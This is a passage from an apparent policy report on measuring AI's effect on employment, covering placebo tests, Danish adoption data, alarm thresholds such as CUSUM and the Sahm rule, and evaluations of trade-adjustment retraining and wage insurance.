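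R = (young exposed − young other) − (older exposed − older other)

Each term is a change in log employment, which is close to a percentage change when small. Subtracting the change for older workers removes anything that affects both age groups equally in an exposed industry, such as a fall in orders. A negative R means young workers did worse in exposed industries than older workers did.

| Change in log employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | Recent period, to late 2025 |
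| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| R | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

In the recent period, young workers' relative employment fell by 16 percent (a log change of −0.178), compared with 15 percent after 2001 and 18 percent after 2008. An alarm based on R would have gone off both earlier times, years before ChatGPT existed. Employers seem to stop hiring beginners into this kind of work whenever they become cautious.

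In both earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, but in the recent period their numbers were steady or slightly up. The recent period also had no recession. Meng and Chen calculated R for 30 overlapping periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008–2009 recession, and nearly all the values fell between −0.084 and +0.083. A value of −0.178 is therefore normal for a recession and its aftermath but very unusual otherwise.

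It is less clear that AI exposure is what the affected industries have in common. Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure labels among industries 999 times, recalculating R each time. Almost none of the shuffles gave a result as large as the real one when any industry could receive any label, but about 12 percent did when they shuffled labels only within broad sectors. Some of the decline may therefore have occurred across whole sectors, such as information or professional services, regardless of each industry's exposure.

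### What Danish records of AI use show

All these studies estimate AI use from the type of job. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) instead asked workers in Denmark whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employer encouraged it. They invited 115,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff, accountants and teachers. Around 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest survey, in late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to tax records showing each respondent's monthly pay, hours and occupation before and after ChatGPT's release.

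Comparing people in the same occupation is a stronger design than comparing different occupations. Suppose two call centres employ similar staff, but only one encourages them to use chatbots. Higher interest rates, a surplus of graduates or a fashion for remote work should affect both. If the one with chatbots then cuts more jobs, AI becomes a much more plausible cause. The comparison still assumes that the two would otherwise have followed the same path, which is easier to believe of two call centres than of programmers and cooks. There is some support for this assumption, since employers' age, size and productivity explained almost none of the differences in whether they encouraged chatbots.

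Pay records from before and after ChatGPT's release help separate the effects of AI from earlier differences between workers. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9 percent more than otherwise similar people who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement. Tax records show that the chatbot users already earned more before ChatGPT was released. With only a one-off survey, researchers might have attributed the difference to AI.

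Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found no average effect on chatbot users' pay or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), had ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. Even people who used chatbots daily, or said they saved more than an hour a day, saw no change in earnings. Users were somewhat more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often a better-paid one.

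Denmark has had the same decline in early-career employment in AI-exposed occupations as the United States. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their young staff any more than other workplaces, and their hiring, departures and total employment were similar too. A study with only exposure scores would have found the decline and might have attributed it to AI.

These findings do not rule out AI as a cause of job loss. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, before it has adopted anything. Or a firm that uses AI well might take customers from one that doesn't, causing job losses at the non-adopter. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss the first effect and could make the second look like evidence that AI protects jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers are small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a steady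 20 percent share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a much milder step than buying software to replace them.

The records also stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. This may matter a great deal, because in Meng and Chen's CPS comparison, young workers in exposed jobs had barely fallen behind by June 2025 but were about 12 percent behind on average from July 2025 to September 2026. A Danish survey from late 2026 would be far more informative about the present than the existing one.

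American studies of firms that adopt AI have produced conflicting results. Meng and Chen cite one by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found slower junior hiring at adopting firms, and another that linked Copilot to more entry-level hiring of software engineers. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identify adopters from the AI skills in their job advertisements. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this works well for chatbots, because a firm can give all its staff a chatbot without advertising for an AI specialist.

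### Checks to run every month

Each month, a statistical office could publish the results of a few standard checks beside its main estimate, even though it could not settle these disputes. Monthly updates are realistic. A study published by 12 August included ADP data for June 2026, and the Stanford team now updates its main results monthly on a public dashboard, according to its summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

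**Earlier placebo periods.** The office would repeat the calculation with false start dates from before generative AI and show where the latest result falls among the earlier results. If, hypothetically, 6 of 30 earlier periods had shown an 8-point gap, another 8-point gap would be weak evidence of an AI effect. The office should show recessions separately because they can produce the same pattern seen since ChatGPT's release. Data that go back only to 2021, like the main ADP sample, are too short for this check. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators go back far enough but come out too late to provide the monthly estimate.

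**Alternative exposure scores.** Meng and Chen applied three exposure scores to the same CPS data for July 2025 to September 2026. Young workers' relative employment fell by about 12 percent with the beta score and about 7 percent with each of the other two, and only the beta result was statistically significant. An office using only one score would have reported either a significant decline or an inconclusive one, depending on the score. In the Quarterly Workforce Indicators for late 2025, all three scores showed falls of 13 to 14 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because Anthropic's observed exposure counts only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had already rated as feasible.

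Comparing jobs within firms requires data on each worker's employer and occupation, which rules out the CPS. Private payroll data include both, as do wage records in the few states that collect occupations, although those records are only quarterly. The comparison can miss AI-driven losses at firms where nearly every job is exposed to AI. If a call-centre company shrinks by half because of AI, it has few other jobs to compare with, so the calculation attributes the loss to problems specific to the company. The office should also keep running the old method whenever it changes how it processes the data. Otherwise, a revision like the one that halved the ADP estimate could look like a change in the job market.

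One way to separate AI from other causes is to compare employers by whether they use AI, rather than jobs by how exposed they are to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states, because the records ADP provides to researchers do not identify firms. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most, and by less in the states that use it least. This is weak evidence that AI caused the difference, because states differ in many other ways. The Census Bureau could do better by linking its survey of firms' AI use to the wage records it already holds. It would need to choose the group of AI-using firms before looking at what happened to their staff, and then keep that group the same. If firms join or leave the group, as they did in Ahn and Carollo's study, that alone can change the result.

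The office could update its adoption figures every two weeks from the survey, but its outcome figures only quarterly from the wage records. If adopters hired fewer young people than similar firms without AI, the case for an AI effect would be much stronger than it is now. If both groups cut hiring equally, as in Denmark, the office should look harder at other causes, and at whether firms are hiring less because of what they expect AI to do.

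## Setting the alarm threshold

Even a well-designed comparison gives a slightly different result every month, so a statistical office needs a rule for when a change is large enough to announce. To write that rule, the office has to decide how large a job loss matters, how soon it must detect one, and how to weigh a false alarm against a missed loss.

### What each mistake costs

The deadline for a warning could be based on how long unemployment benefits last. California pays them for up to 26 weeks, so someone who loses a job on 1 January exhausts them in early July. A warning that takes longer than six months comes too late for the first people affected.

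A false alarm is a signal of AI job loss when none above the chosen size has occurred. It wastes money and makes the next alarm easier to ignore. A missed loss leaves displaced workers without help that might have reached them. If the office can put rough costs on both mistakes, it should raise the alarm when

p > F / (F + M)

where p is the probability that the loss is real, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a real loss. With invented costs of $20 million for a false alarm and $80 million for a missed loss, it should act whenever the probability exceeds 20 percent. The usual 5 percent significance test ignores both costs. It limits only how often chance alone would set off the alarm.

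California has not published a threshold. California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) describes the tracker's purpose as early warning but gives no figure for distinguishing a warning from an ordinary month. The monthly updates compare each change with "recent historical fluctuations" but do not give the range of those fluctuations.

### The smallest change a survey can detect

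The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a given design will find with a stated probability, usually 80 percent. For an estimate whose errors follow a bell curve, it is

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true change were exactly that size, about half of all estimates would fall short. For 80 percent of estimates to be significant, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

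Meng and Chen estimate that the unemployment gap rose by 0.21 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.58. A 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 0.19 points. The minimum detectable effect is therefore about 0.52 points, even with 38 months of pooled data.

If the exposed group has 40 million workers, 0.52 points is about 210,000 extra unemployed people at any one time. The number who lose jobs is much larger, because people keep leaving unemployment. Meng and Chen assume that 45 percent leave each month, either for a job or because they stop looking. At that rate, about 94,000 extra people would have to become unemployed every month to keep the total 210,000 higher. The comparison could therefore miss more than a million job losses a year.

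Thirty-eight months is too long to wait for an early warning. If each month's error were independent, using only three months of data would multiply the standard error by √(38/3), or about 3.6, and raise the minimum detectable effect to 1.9 points, or about 740,000 people.

That is probably too pessimistic. Meng and Chen calculated their interval by resampling groups of occupations, so it includes differences between occupations that averaging over more months would not remove, and sampling error is a smaller part of the total. The CPS interviews roughly 11,000 workers in the exposed group and 14,000 in the unexposed group each month. With unemployment rates of 3 and 5 percent, sampling alone would give a three-month average of the gap a standard error of about 0.14 points. Combining this with the original 0.19 gives a standard error of about 0.23 points and a minimum detectable effect of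 0.65 points, or 260,000 people.

The second calculation leaves out seasonal swings and short-lived shocks, so the answer is probably between the two. One point, or 400,000 people, seems a reasonable figure to plan with.

The office also needs to know how much the gap moves without AI. Meng and Chen repeated the calculation for November 2015 to January 2019 and found an increase of 0.31 points, more than in the period since ChatGPT's release. An alarm set at 0.3 points would have gone off in early 2019.

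In Anthropic's original version of the test, the change in the gap was indistinguishable from zero. Massenkoff and McCrory illustrate what the test could detect with a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubles from 3 to 6 percent. That three-point rise, about 1.2 million extra unemployed people, is three times their rough detection limit of one point. In a more extreme case, every worker in the most exposed tenth loses their job. Unemployment in the top quarter would then reach 43 percent and the national rate would rise from 4 to 13 percent, which would be obvious without a special statistic.

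Without a comparison group, an alarm that tracks workers exposed to AI could go off because of a general slowdown. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers, but it had also risen by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

### What null results leave open

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks changes in the mix of jobs Americans hold and how long people from occupations exposed to AI stay unemployed. According to Fortune (2026), it found mostly stability and no major disruption across the economy. This can mean that AI has had little effect or that the test is too weak to detect one.

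Meng and Chen tried to tell these apart by calculating how much job loss the data can rule out. Their benchmark is "full conversion", in which all the time workers save by using AI becomes lost employment. Over the period they matched to the Budget Lab's comparison, workers saved about 0.36 hours per hour of AI use. Under full conversion, an occupation that did 10 percent of its work with AI would therefore lose about 3.6 percent of its employment.

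They then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison using CPS data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 1.3 percent relative to the others, with an interval from a 5.0 percent relative fall to a 7.6 percent rise. Their figures imply that AI's share of working time was about 12.8 percentage points higher in the more exposed group. Dividing the 5.0 percent fall by 12.8 gives 0.39, the largest response consistent with the interval. Full conversion requires a response of 0.36, or a relative fall of about 4.6 percent, so the comparison can't rule it out.

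Workers recently reported saving around 2 percent of their hours, and 2 percent of the 155 million jobs in the quarterly census is about 3 million. The study's finding of "no clear effect" is compatible with a very large job loss, although there is no sign in the study that one has happened. Its central estimate has occupations exposed to AI growing slightly faster.

The gap between 0.39 and 0.36 is small enough for technical choices to matter. One version of the calculation, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, excluded full conversion when it used 499 random resamples of the data. When Meng and Chen increased that number to nearly two million, the bound came out at 0.38 and no longer excluded full conversion. An office with a fixed threshold should run enough simulations that its alarm doesn't depend on the random draws. A second comparison, following a design by Bharat Chandar, was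 further from excluding full conversion, with a bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

These bounds hold only if every occupation responds to AI in the same way, workers in the time-use survey resemble those in the CPS, and the two groups of occupations would have grown alike without AI. Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they chose which occupations to include after seeing the results.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI use rises in proportion to observed exposure. Across 22 broad occupation groups, hours of AI use rose with exposure only 23 percent as steeply as this assumption implies, though the estimate is imprecise. If the same were true of detailed occupations, AI's share of working time would differ by only about 3 percentage points between the groups being compared, and full conversion would lower relative employment by only about 1 percent. The comparison would have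 little chance of detecting a drop that small. Meng and Chen recommend that trackers publish AI hours by occupation, which would replace the assumption with a measurement.

More employment data would also help. In a separate comparison using the yearly employer survey of occupations, the standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent before the worst case reached the full-conversion benchmark. That would require four to eight times as much data if error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

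### Fourteen regions, every month

Claims data arrive quickly and have no sampling error, but they allow so many comparisons that some will look alarming by chance. The California tracker divides the state into 14 regions. Suppose it tested each one every month for an unusual rise in claims from highly exposed occupations, at the 5 percent level. It would run 168 tests a year and, with no AI job loss, raise about eight false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any month would be 51 percent.

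Because the regions share an economy and the tracker averages each month with the two before it, false alarms would tend to come in clusters, but there would still be about eight a year on average. Also testing education groups, industries and both exposure measures would add many more false alarms.

If one region a year suffered a real loss and the test always caught it, only about one alarm in nine (11 percent) would be genuine, which is below the 20 percent needed to justify acting under the invented costs.

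The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Testing at the 0.3 percent level would cut false alarms to about one every two years, but for a test that looks only for increases, it would raise the minimum detectable effect from about 2.5 to 3.6 standard errors. The threshold would also be hard to set because California's claims series has only three full years before the pandemic. That is far too few to show how large an increase occurs in only three months out of a thousand, so the office would have to assume a normal distribution, which may not fit the data.

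A running-sum test, which statisticians call a CUSUM, is better at catching small rises that last. Each month the office calculates z, the amount by which claims exceed the expected number, measured in standard deviations. It then updates the sum:

S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum drift back towards zero in normal times. The alarm goes off when the sum passes a fixed limit, such as 4. Suppose z is 1.1, 1.4, 0.3, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.6 in six successive months. None of these values would pass a 5 percent test for an increase on its own. But the sum rises to 0.6, 1.5, 1.3, 2.3, 3.0 and 4.1, so the alarm goes off in the sixth month.

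The table compares the three rules, assuming that errors are independent from month to month and follow a bell curve. The running sum should therefore use single months of claims instead of the tracker's three-month averages.

| Rule for each region | False alarms a year, all 14 regions | Months of data to catch a lasting rise of 1 standard deviation | Months of data to catch a lasting rise of 3 standard deviations |
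| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent test | 8.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 percent test | 0.5 | 25 | 2 |
| Running sum with a limit of 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |

For the same number of false alarms, the running sum takes about a third as long to detect a small, lasting rise and is at most slightly slower to detect a large one.

### The Sahm rule

Economists already have a well-known rule for signaling a recession. Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve, proposed it in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019) as a way to start stimulus payments automatically. The rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months. If the low was 4.0 percent, the signal comes when the average reaches 4.5 percent. Sahm explains that measuring a change instead of a fixed level allows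 for shifts in the normal rate of unemployment.

Anyone can check the Sahm rule's calculation and see if someone moves the threshold after seeing the data. The St. Louis Fed has published the indicator as the *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* since October 2019. The press also covers its near misses. With unemployment at 4.6 percent in November 2025, economists at Moody's warned that the rule was close to triggering (Fortune, 2025).

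The Richmond Fed's *SOS! Signaling Recessions Earlier* reports that the Sahm rule caught all seven recessions since 1971, on average 3.4 months after they began, with delays of one to eight months. The rule also gave false signals in 2003 and 2024. In *A better Sahm rule?* (2025), O'Trakoun and Scavette cite three more false signals, in 1959, 1967 and 1976, using the figures available at the time. Yet the summary of Sahm's 2019 proposal said the rule would have given no false signals in the previous 50 years. An AI alarm should have a similar public list of errors, based on data as first published.

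O'Trakoun and Scavette propose a version that uses benefit claims. It signals a recession when the 26-week average of the share of insured workers drawing benefits rises more than 0.2 percentage points above its low of the previous year. It gave no false signals from 1971 to 2024 and was about a month faster on average. But they tested it on the seven recessions they already knew about when they designed it, so it will probably perform less well in future.

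Economists at the San Francisco Fed apply the Sahm rule to each state and count the states that trigger it. In *Tracking Labor Market Stress*, Garimella, Jordà and Singh (2025) found that the country had always been in recession when the count first reached 30 or more, apart from a brief exception in July 2024. Their later paper, *A New Labor Market Stress Indicator* (2025), put that month's count at only 25, which removed the exception. Revised data or changes in method could explain the difference. An alarm triggered by a count just above the threshold may therefore be reversed at the next update.

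Another way to limit false alarms is to require several places to pass the test at once. If California's 14 regions were independent, four or more would pass a 5 percent test by chance in the same month only about once in 20 years. But AI job loss might start in one place, such as the San Francisco Bay Area, and this rule wouldn't trigger an alarm until the losses spread.

Analysts can count the Sahm rule's hits and misses because a committee of economists eventually decides when each recession began. They can't test an AI alarm this way because nobody keeps an official list of AI job losses. An office could instead add artificial losses to old claims data, for instance 2,000 extra claims a month from exposed occupations, and record how long its rule takes to trigger.

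### A sample rule

The following rule for California uses claims as the fast signal and quarterly wage filings as the slower confirmation.

1. Each month, the state compares claims from highly exposed occupations with the number it would expect given claims from less exposed ones. It divides the difference by the usual monthly variation and updates the running sum.
2. When the sum passes 2, the state declares a watch.
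3. During a watch, it compares employment in highly exposed industries with employment in other industries. If the exposed industries have fallen behind by more than chance would produce 5 percent of the time, it declares an alarm.
4. It makes this check for each of the first three quarters after claims began to rise. If none confirms the loss, it cancels the watch and publishes the cancellation.
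5. If the Sahm rule has triggered, the state still publishes the result but does not attribute it to AI, because earlier recessions produced similar patterns among young workers.

Suppose AI causes 5,000 extra layoffs a month among highly exposed workers in California from 1 January 2027, and employers do not refill the jobs. Suppose also that half of these workers file claims, a little below the 58 percent in the state's test on mass layoffs. That would add 2,500 claims a month to the roughly 50,000 that highly exposed workers now file, an increase of 5 percent.

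Suppose also that the usual monthly variation is 5 percent. This is a guess, but it fits the California Policy Lab's recent updates, in which the three-month average moved by 1 to 4 percent a month. Finally, suppose the exposed industries have 4 million jobs and their employment relative to other industries normally varies by 0.4 percent. The table shows what would happen if claims figures came out two weeks after each month ends and wage filings five months after each quarter ends.

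| Date | What the state learns | Extra layoffs by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of May 2027 | The running sum passes 2, on average, and the watch begins | 25,000 |
| Late August 2027 | First-quarter filings, with a 20 percent chance of confirming the loss | 40,000 |
| Late November 2027 | Second-quarter filings, with a 50 percent chance | 55,000 |
| Late February 2028 | Third-quarter filings, with an 85 percent chance | 70,000 |

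The watch would usually begin before January's claimants ran out of benefits in early July, but the alarm would come too late for them. California could shorten the wait by analysing the filings itself two months after each quarter ended, which would bring the third-quarter check forward to late November. The watch would begin around mid-March if there were 10,000 extra layoffs a month, but not until around mid-November if there were 2,500.

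Even without AI job losses, the running sum would trigger a watch about once every three years. The three checks on wage filings would wrongly confirm at most 15 percent of these watches, so a false alarm would occur about once in 22 years. This assumes that errors in claims and wage filings are unrelated, but a slump in the technology industry would affect both. If half of all false watches led to an alarm, a false alarm would occur every six or seven years.

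Waiting for the wage filings can catch false alarms that a higher limit on the running sum would not prevent. Raising the limit from 2 to about 3.7 would also reduce false alarms to one in 22 years, and a claims-only alarm would then come in early September 2027 on average, but the higher limit protects only against random noise. If a new website made office workers more likely to apply for benefits, claims from exposed occupations would rise and stay high without any extra layoffs, and the running sum would eventually pass any limit. Employment in the wage filings would not change, so the state would have a reason to cancel the watch.

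Neither stage would detect a fall in hiring like the one Tucker found, because a watch begins only when people file claims. To detect such a fall, California would need a second running sum for the number of young people starting jobs in exposed industries. With the current lag in those figures, the state would first see a drop about nine months after the quarter in which it began.

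## What evaluations of trade-adjustment retraining found

A warning of AI job loss is useful only if it leads to help that works. The closest American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme created in 1962 for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Evaluations of the programme have produced conflicting results. One found that four years after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 a year less than similar workers. Another found that eligible workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years.

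### What TAA offered

The Department of Labor certified groups of workers, not individuals. If it found that imports or a move abroad had caused a plant's layoffs, everyone who lost a job there during a period of about three years could use the programme.

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) describes the rules that Congress passed in 2002. TAA paid for up to two years of occupational training. Ordinary unemployment insurance benefits usually run out after 26 weeks. TAA then paid the same weekly amount for another 26 weeks to workers who were training, had finished training or had a waiver. Workers still in training could get 52 weeks more. Someone on a two-year course could draw benefits for 104 weeks, and for up to 26 more if they took remedial classes.

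*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) reports that between 2001 and 2016 the median TAA participant received about $15,000 a year in extended benefits and $7,500 a year for training. Most participants took vocational courses, and fewer than 1 percent trained on the job or as apprentices. TAA also covered most of the cost of looking for work elsewhere or moving to take it, but these grants made up less than 0.1 percent of spending. A tax credit paid 65 percent of the cost of health insurance.

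Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance, which covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. TAA paid up to half the gap for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. A machinist whose pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000 a year could get $5,000 a year.

### Participants four years later

The research firm Social Policy Research Associates directed the main official evaluation of TAA, and another firm, Mathematica, ran the surveys and much of the analysis of the program's effects. They could not run a randomised trial because the law entitled every eligible worker to TAA. Schochet and colleagues instead compared participants with other UI claimants who had lost manufacturing jobs in the same local areas in 2005 and 2006. They matched the two groups on personal characteristics and work history, and interviewed them by telephone over four years. The 26 states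 in the study had about 90 percent of the country's eligible workers.

| | TAA participants | Matched UI claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took education or training | 66% | 27% |
| Average time in education or training | 49 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Gained a credential or degree | 51% | 21% |
| Time worked in the fourth year | 33 weeks | 35 weeks |

TAA got people into training, but it did not raise their pay within four years. In the fourth year, participants earned about $3,300 less than the matched claimants. Even with the extra benefits, their total income over the period was lower, and they were less likely to have health insurance. Younger participants had roughly caught up by the end of the period, while older ones were still behind.

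Only 37 percent of people who took occupational training were working in the occupation they had trained for. The share was over half for those who had trained as healthcare practitioners or as production and transport workers, but about a third for those who had trained for office and administrative jobs, so retraining for office work was one of the less reliable choices even before language models.

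### Eligible workers ten years later

Hyman used the way cases were assigned to investigators to approximate a randomised trial. Each group's application, or petition, went to an investigator in Washington, and some investigators approved more petitions than others. Within an industry, the department assigned cases mainly by workload, so similar groups of laid-off workers could get different decisions depending on who reviewed their petitions.

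An example with invented numbers shows how that produces an estimate. Suppose lenient investigators approve 62 percent of workers and strict ones approve 50 percent of similar workers. Years later, the workers with lenient investigators earn $600 a year more on average. If approval is the only thing that differed, the $600 comes entirely from the 12 percent of workers whose approval depended on the investigator. The average effect on those workers is $600 divided by 0.12, or $5,000 a year.

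The method fails if lenient investigators tended to get workers with better prospects. Hyman found that an investigator's leniency was almost unrelated to workers' previous earnings and other characteristics, after adjusting for industry and the investigator's experience in it.

The study linked petitions to wage records for about 300,000 workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia. Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while training. Ten years after the decision, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without TAA. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

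By the tenth year, though, both groups were earning the same amount per year. The advantage faded only in states where training was brief, so Hyman suspects that short courses taught skills that employers soon stopped wanting.

Hyman estimates that TAA returned between 0 and 9.1 percent a year, after counting training, benefits and lost earnings as costs. This is probably too low, because many approved workers never enrolled, which dilutes the measured gain. But at the bottom of the range, TAA only just paid for itself, even with a gain of $50,000 per worker.

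### Why the two evaluations disagree

One reason participants earned less than the matched claimants in the fourth year is who chose to enter the programme. Mathematica first identified participants by their receipt of TAA's extended benefits, which began only after ordinary unemployment insurance had run out. Most participants had therefore gone about half a year without settling into a new job, while the matched claimants included people who had found work within weeks. Participants could have earned less even if TAA had no effect.

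Schochet and colleagues tested this by comparing participants with claimants who had also used up their UI. In the final quarter of the study, participants were more likely to have a job than these claimants and earned about the same. That comparison probably overstates TAA's benefits, because some participants would have gone back to work before using up their UI if they had not been in a TAA course. The true effect on earnings around the fourth year is probably between a loss of $3,300 a year and no change.

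Hyman's comparison avoids this problem because it includes everyone who lost a job at a plant whose petition was approved or refused, whether or not they enrolled. However, its results apply to workers whose petitions could plausibly have been either approved or refused, and they provide little evidence about plants that imports had obviously ruined. The sample also excludes anyone who had earned $50,000 or more a year, and it mostly represents stand-alone factories in rural areas.

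Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used 37 randomised trials of training and employment programmes to measure how wrong a matched comparison can be. They re-estimated each programme's effect without the trial's control group, using two standard matching and adjustment methods from the 1980s and 1990s. The typical error from bias was $4,000 to $4,500 a year, more than the $3,300 loss that Mathematica found. Mathematica matched workers within local areas, so its error may well be smaller, but a poor match could account for the whole loss.

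The recession also matters because many participants finished their courses and looked for work in 2008 and 2009, when employers were cutting jobs. Most of the matched claimants had gone back to work before then.

The remaining difference is the length of the follow-up. Training lowers earnings at first and can raise them only later, so a programme can look harmful after four years and still pay off by ten. Suppose a laid-off machinist would earn $30,000 a year without retraining. If she retrains, she works part-time for two years, spends two more as a beginner in her new occupation, and then earns $37,000 a year.

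| Years after job loss | Yearly pay without retraining | Yearly pay with retraining | Total gain or loss by the end of the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | $30,000 | $15,000 | −$30,000 |
| 3–4 | $30,000 | $27,000 | −$36,000 |
| 5–10 | $30,000 | $37,000 | +$6,000 |

An evaluation that ended after four years would show that retraining had cost the worker $36,000 and that she was still earning $3,000 a year less than she would have without it. Her total gains don't exceed her losses until the tenth year.

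The difference in follow-up length can't explain the whole disagreement, though. The workers in Hyman's study lost $10,000 while training and were $50,000 ahead after ten years, so they must have gained $60,000 after the training. If those gains began in the third year and shrank steadily to zero by the tenth, they would have been about $15,000 in the third year and $13,000 in the fourth. The workers would then have been about $18,000 ahead by the end of the fourth year, when Mathematica's study stopped. Most of the gap between the two evaluations probably comes from the recession and from differences in who entered the programme.

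Hyman's estimate of TAA's causal effect seems the more trustworthy of the two. But even by that estimate, the programme took years to pay off and did not permanently raise participants' earnings.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance encourages people to go back to work sooner instead of spending up to two years in training. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied its effects by comparing workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the minimum age for eligibility. The two groups are much alike, but only the older workers can receive wage insurance.

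Other rules also change at 50, most importantly those for disability insurance, which can lead people to stop working. The study therefore measured the change at age 50 among workers whose TAA petitions had failed, and subtracted it from the change among approved workers. For instance, if employment rose by 7 percentage points at age 50 among approved workers and fell by 3 points among refused ones, the effect of wage insurance would be 10 points.

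The study covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. In the two years after losing their jobs, workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed than workers just too young to qualify. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then the eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. This was a gain of about 26 percent over the $68,630 that the younger workers had earned.

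Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers spent nearly four months less out of work over the four years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found no sign of lower wages in the new jobs, although a subsidy for low pay could push people into worse ones. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry, which had been one of the hopes for the policy. The government gained money overall, because it collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

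The comparison may favour wage insurance somewhat, because workers just under 50 still had the rest of TAA, which encouraged them to train, and people earn less while they train. Over four years, a programme that gets people back to work quickly will tend to do better than one that sends them to college. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance still has the advantage of producing its gains early, when displaced workers are most likely to be short of money.

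Minor eligibility rules can undermine wage insurance. Canada offered randomly chosen workers in five cities 75 percent of the gap between their old and new pay, but only if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few did, and the effects were modest. Germany required workers to apply before starting the new job, and few people used its scheme.

### Trials of ordinary job training

TAA helped only workers who had lost jobs to trade. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 paid for services for a much wider group through two programmes, one for adults in general and one for dislocated workers, roughly those who had been laid off. The Department of Labor tested both programmes in a randomised trial in 28 local areas.

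The trial assigned some job seekers to basic services such as job listings, and a second group to basic services plus one-to-one help from staff. A third group was offered all of this plus funding for training. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of offering the funding. After 30 months, one-to-one help from staff had raised earnings, but the offer of training funding had not.

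This does not prove that the training was useless. People without the funding could still pay for a course in other ways, so the groups in the trial differed less in training than their labels suggest. Thirty months may also be too early to judge, since the machinist in the earlier example would still have been behind at that point. But *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) cites ten-year evaluations in which federally funded retraining did not improve outcomes either, so a longer follow-up may not show a benefit.

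Evidence on retraining programmes more broadly is slightly more favourable. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, by the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff, combines 56 randomised American studies. On average, offering someone a place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The government recovered more than half of its spending through taxes and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall.

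A gain of $1,000 a year helps, but it is small compared with what displaced workers lose. A worker whose pay falls from $50,000 to $40,000 a year would recover a tenth of the loss.

### Training tied to a sector

A few programmes do far better than average. Each works with employers in a single well-paid industry, teaches the skills those employers want, and places trainees in internships or jobs there. One of them, Year Up United, raised participants' earnings by $9,627 a year in a 2013–2014 trial, according to Chetty and colleagues.

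The gains also seem to last, unlike those from TAA. Chetty and colleagues found that programmes with large gains after two years generally still had them 10 to 15 years after enrolment. Nine in ten Year Up participants changed jobs within five years. Those who did still earned $5,762 a year more than they would have otherwise, so the programme apparently improved their careers beyond the first job they got after it.

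Most of the long-term evidence comes from outside the trials. Chetty and colleagues used nationwide tax records to predict what each participant would have earned without the programme, based on people with similar work histories and backgrounds. Across the 37 trials, this method's typical error was about $2,100 a year, roughly the same as the trials' own error. They could then use it for places and years without a trial.

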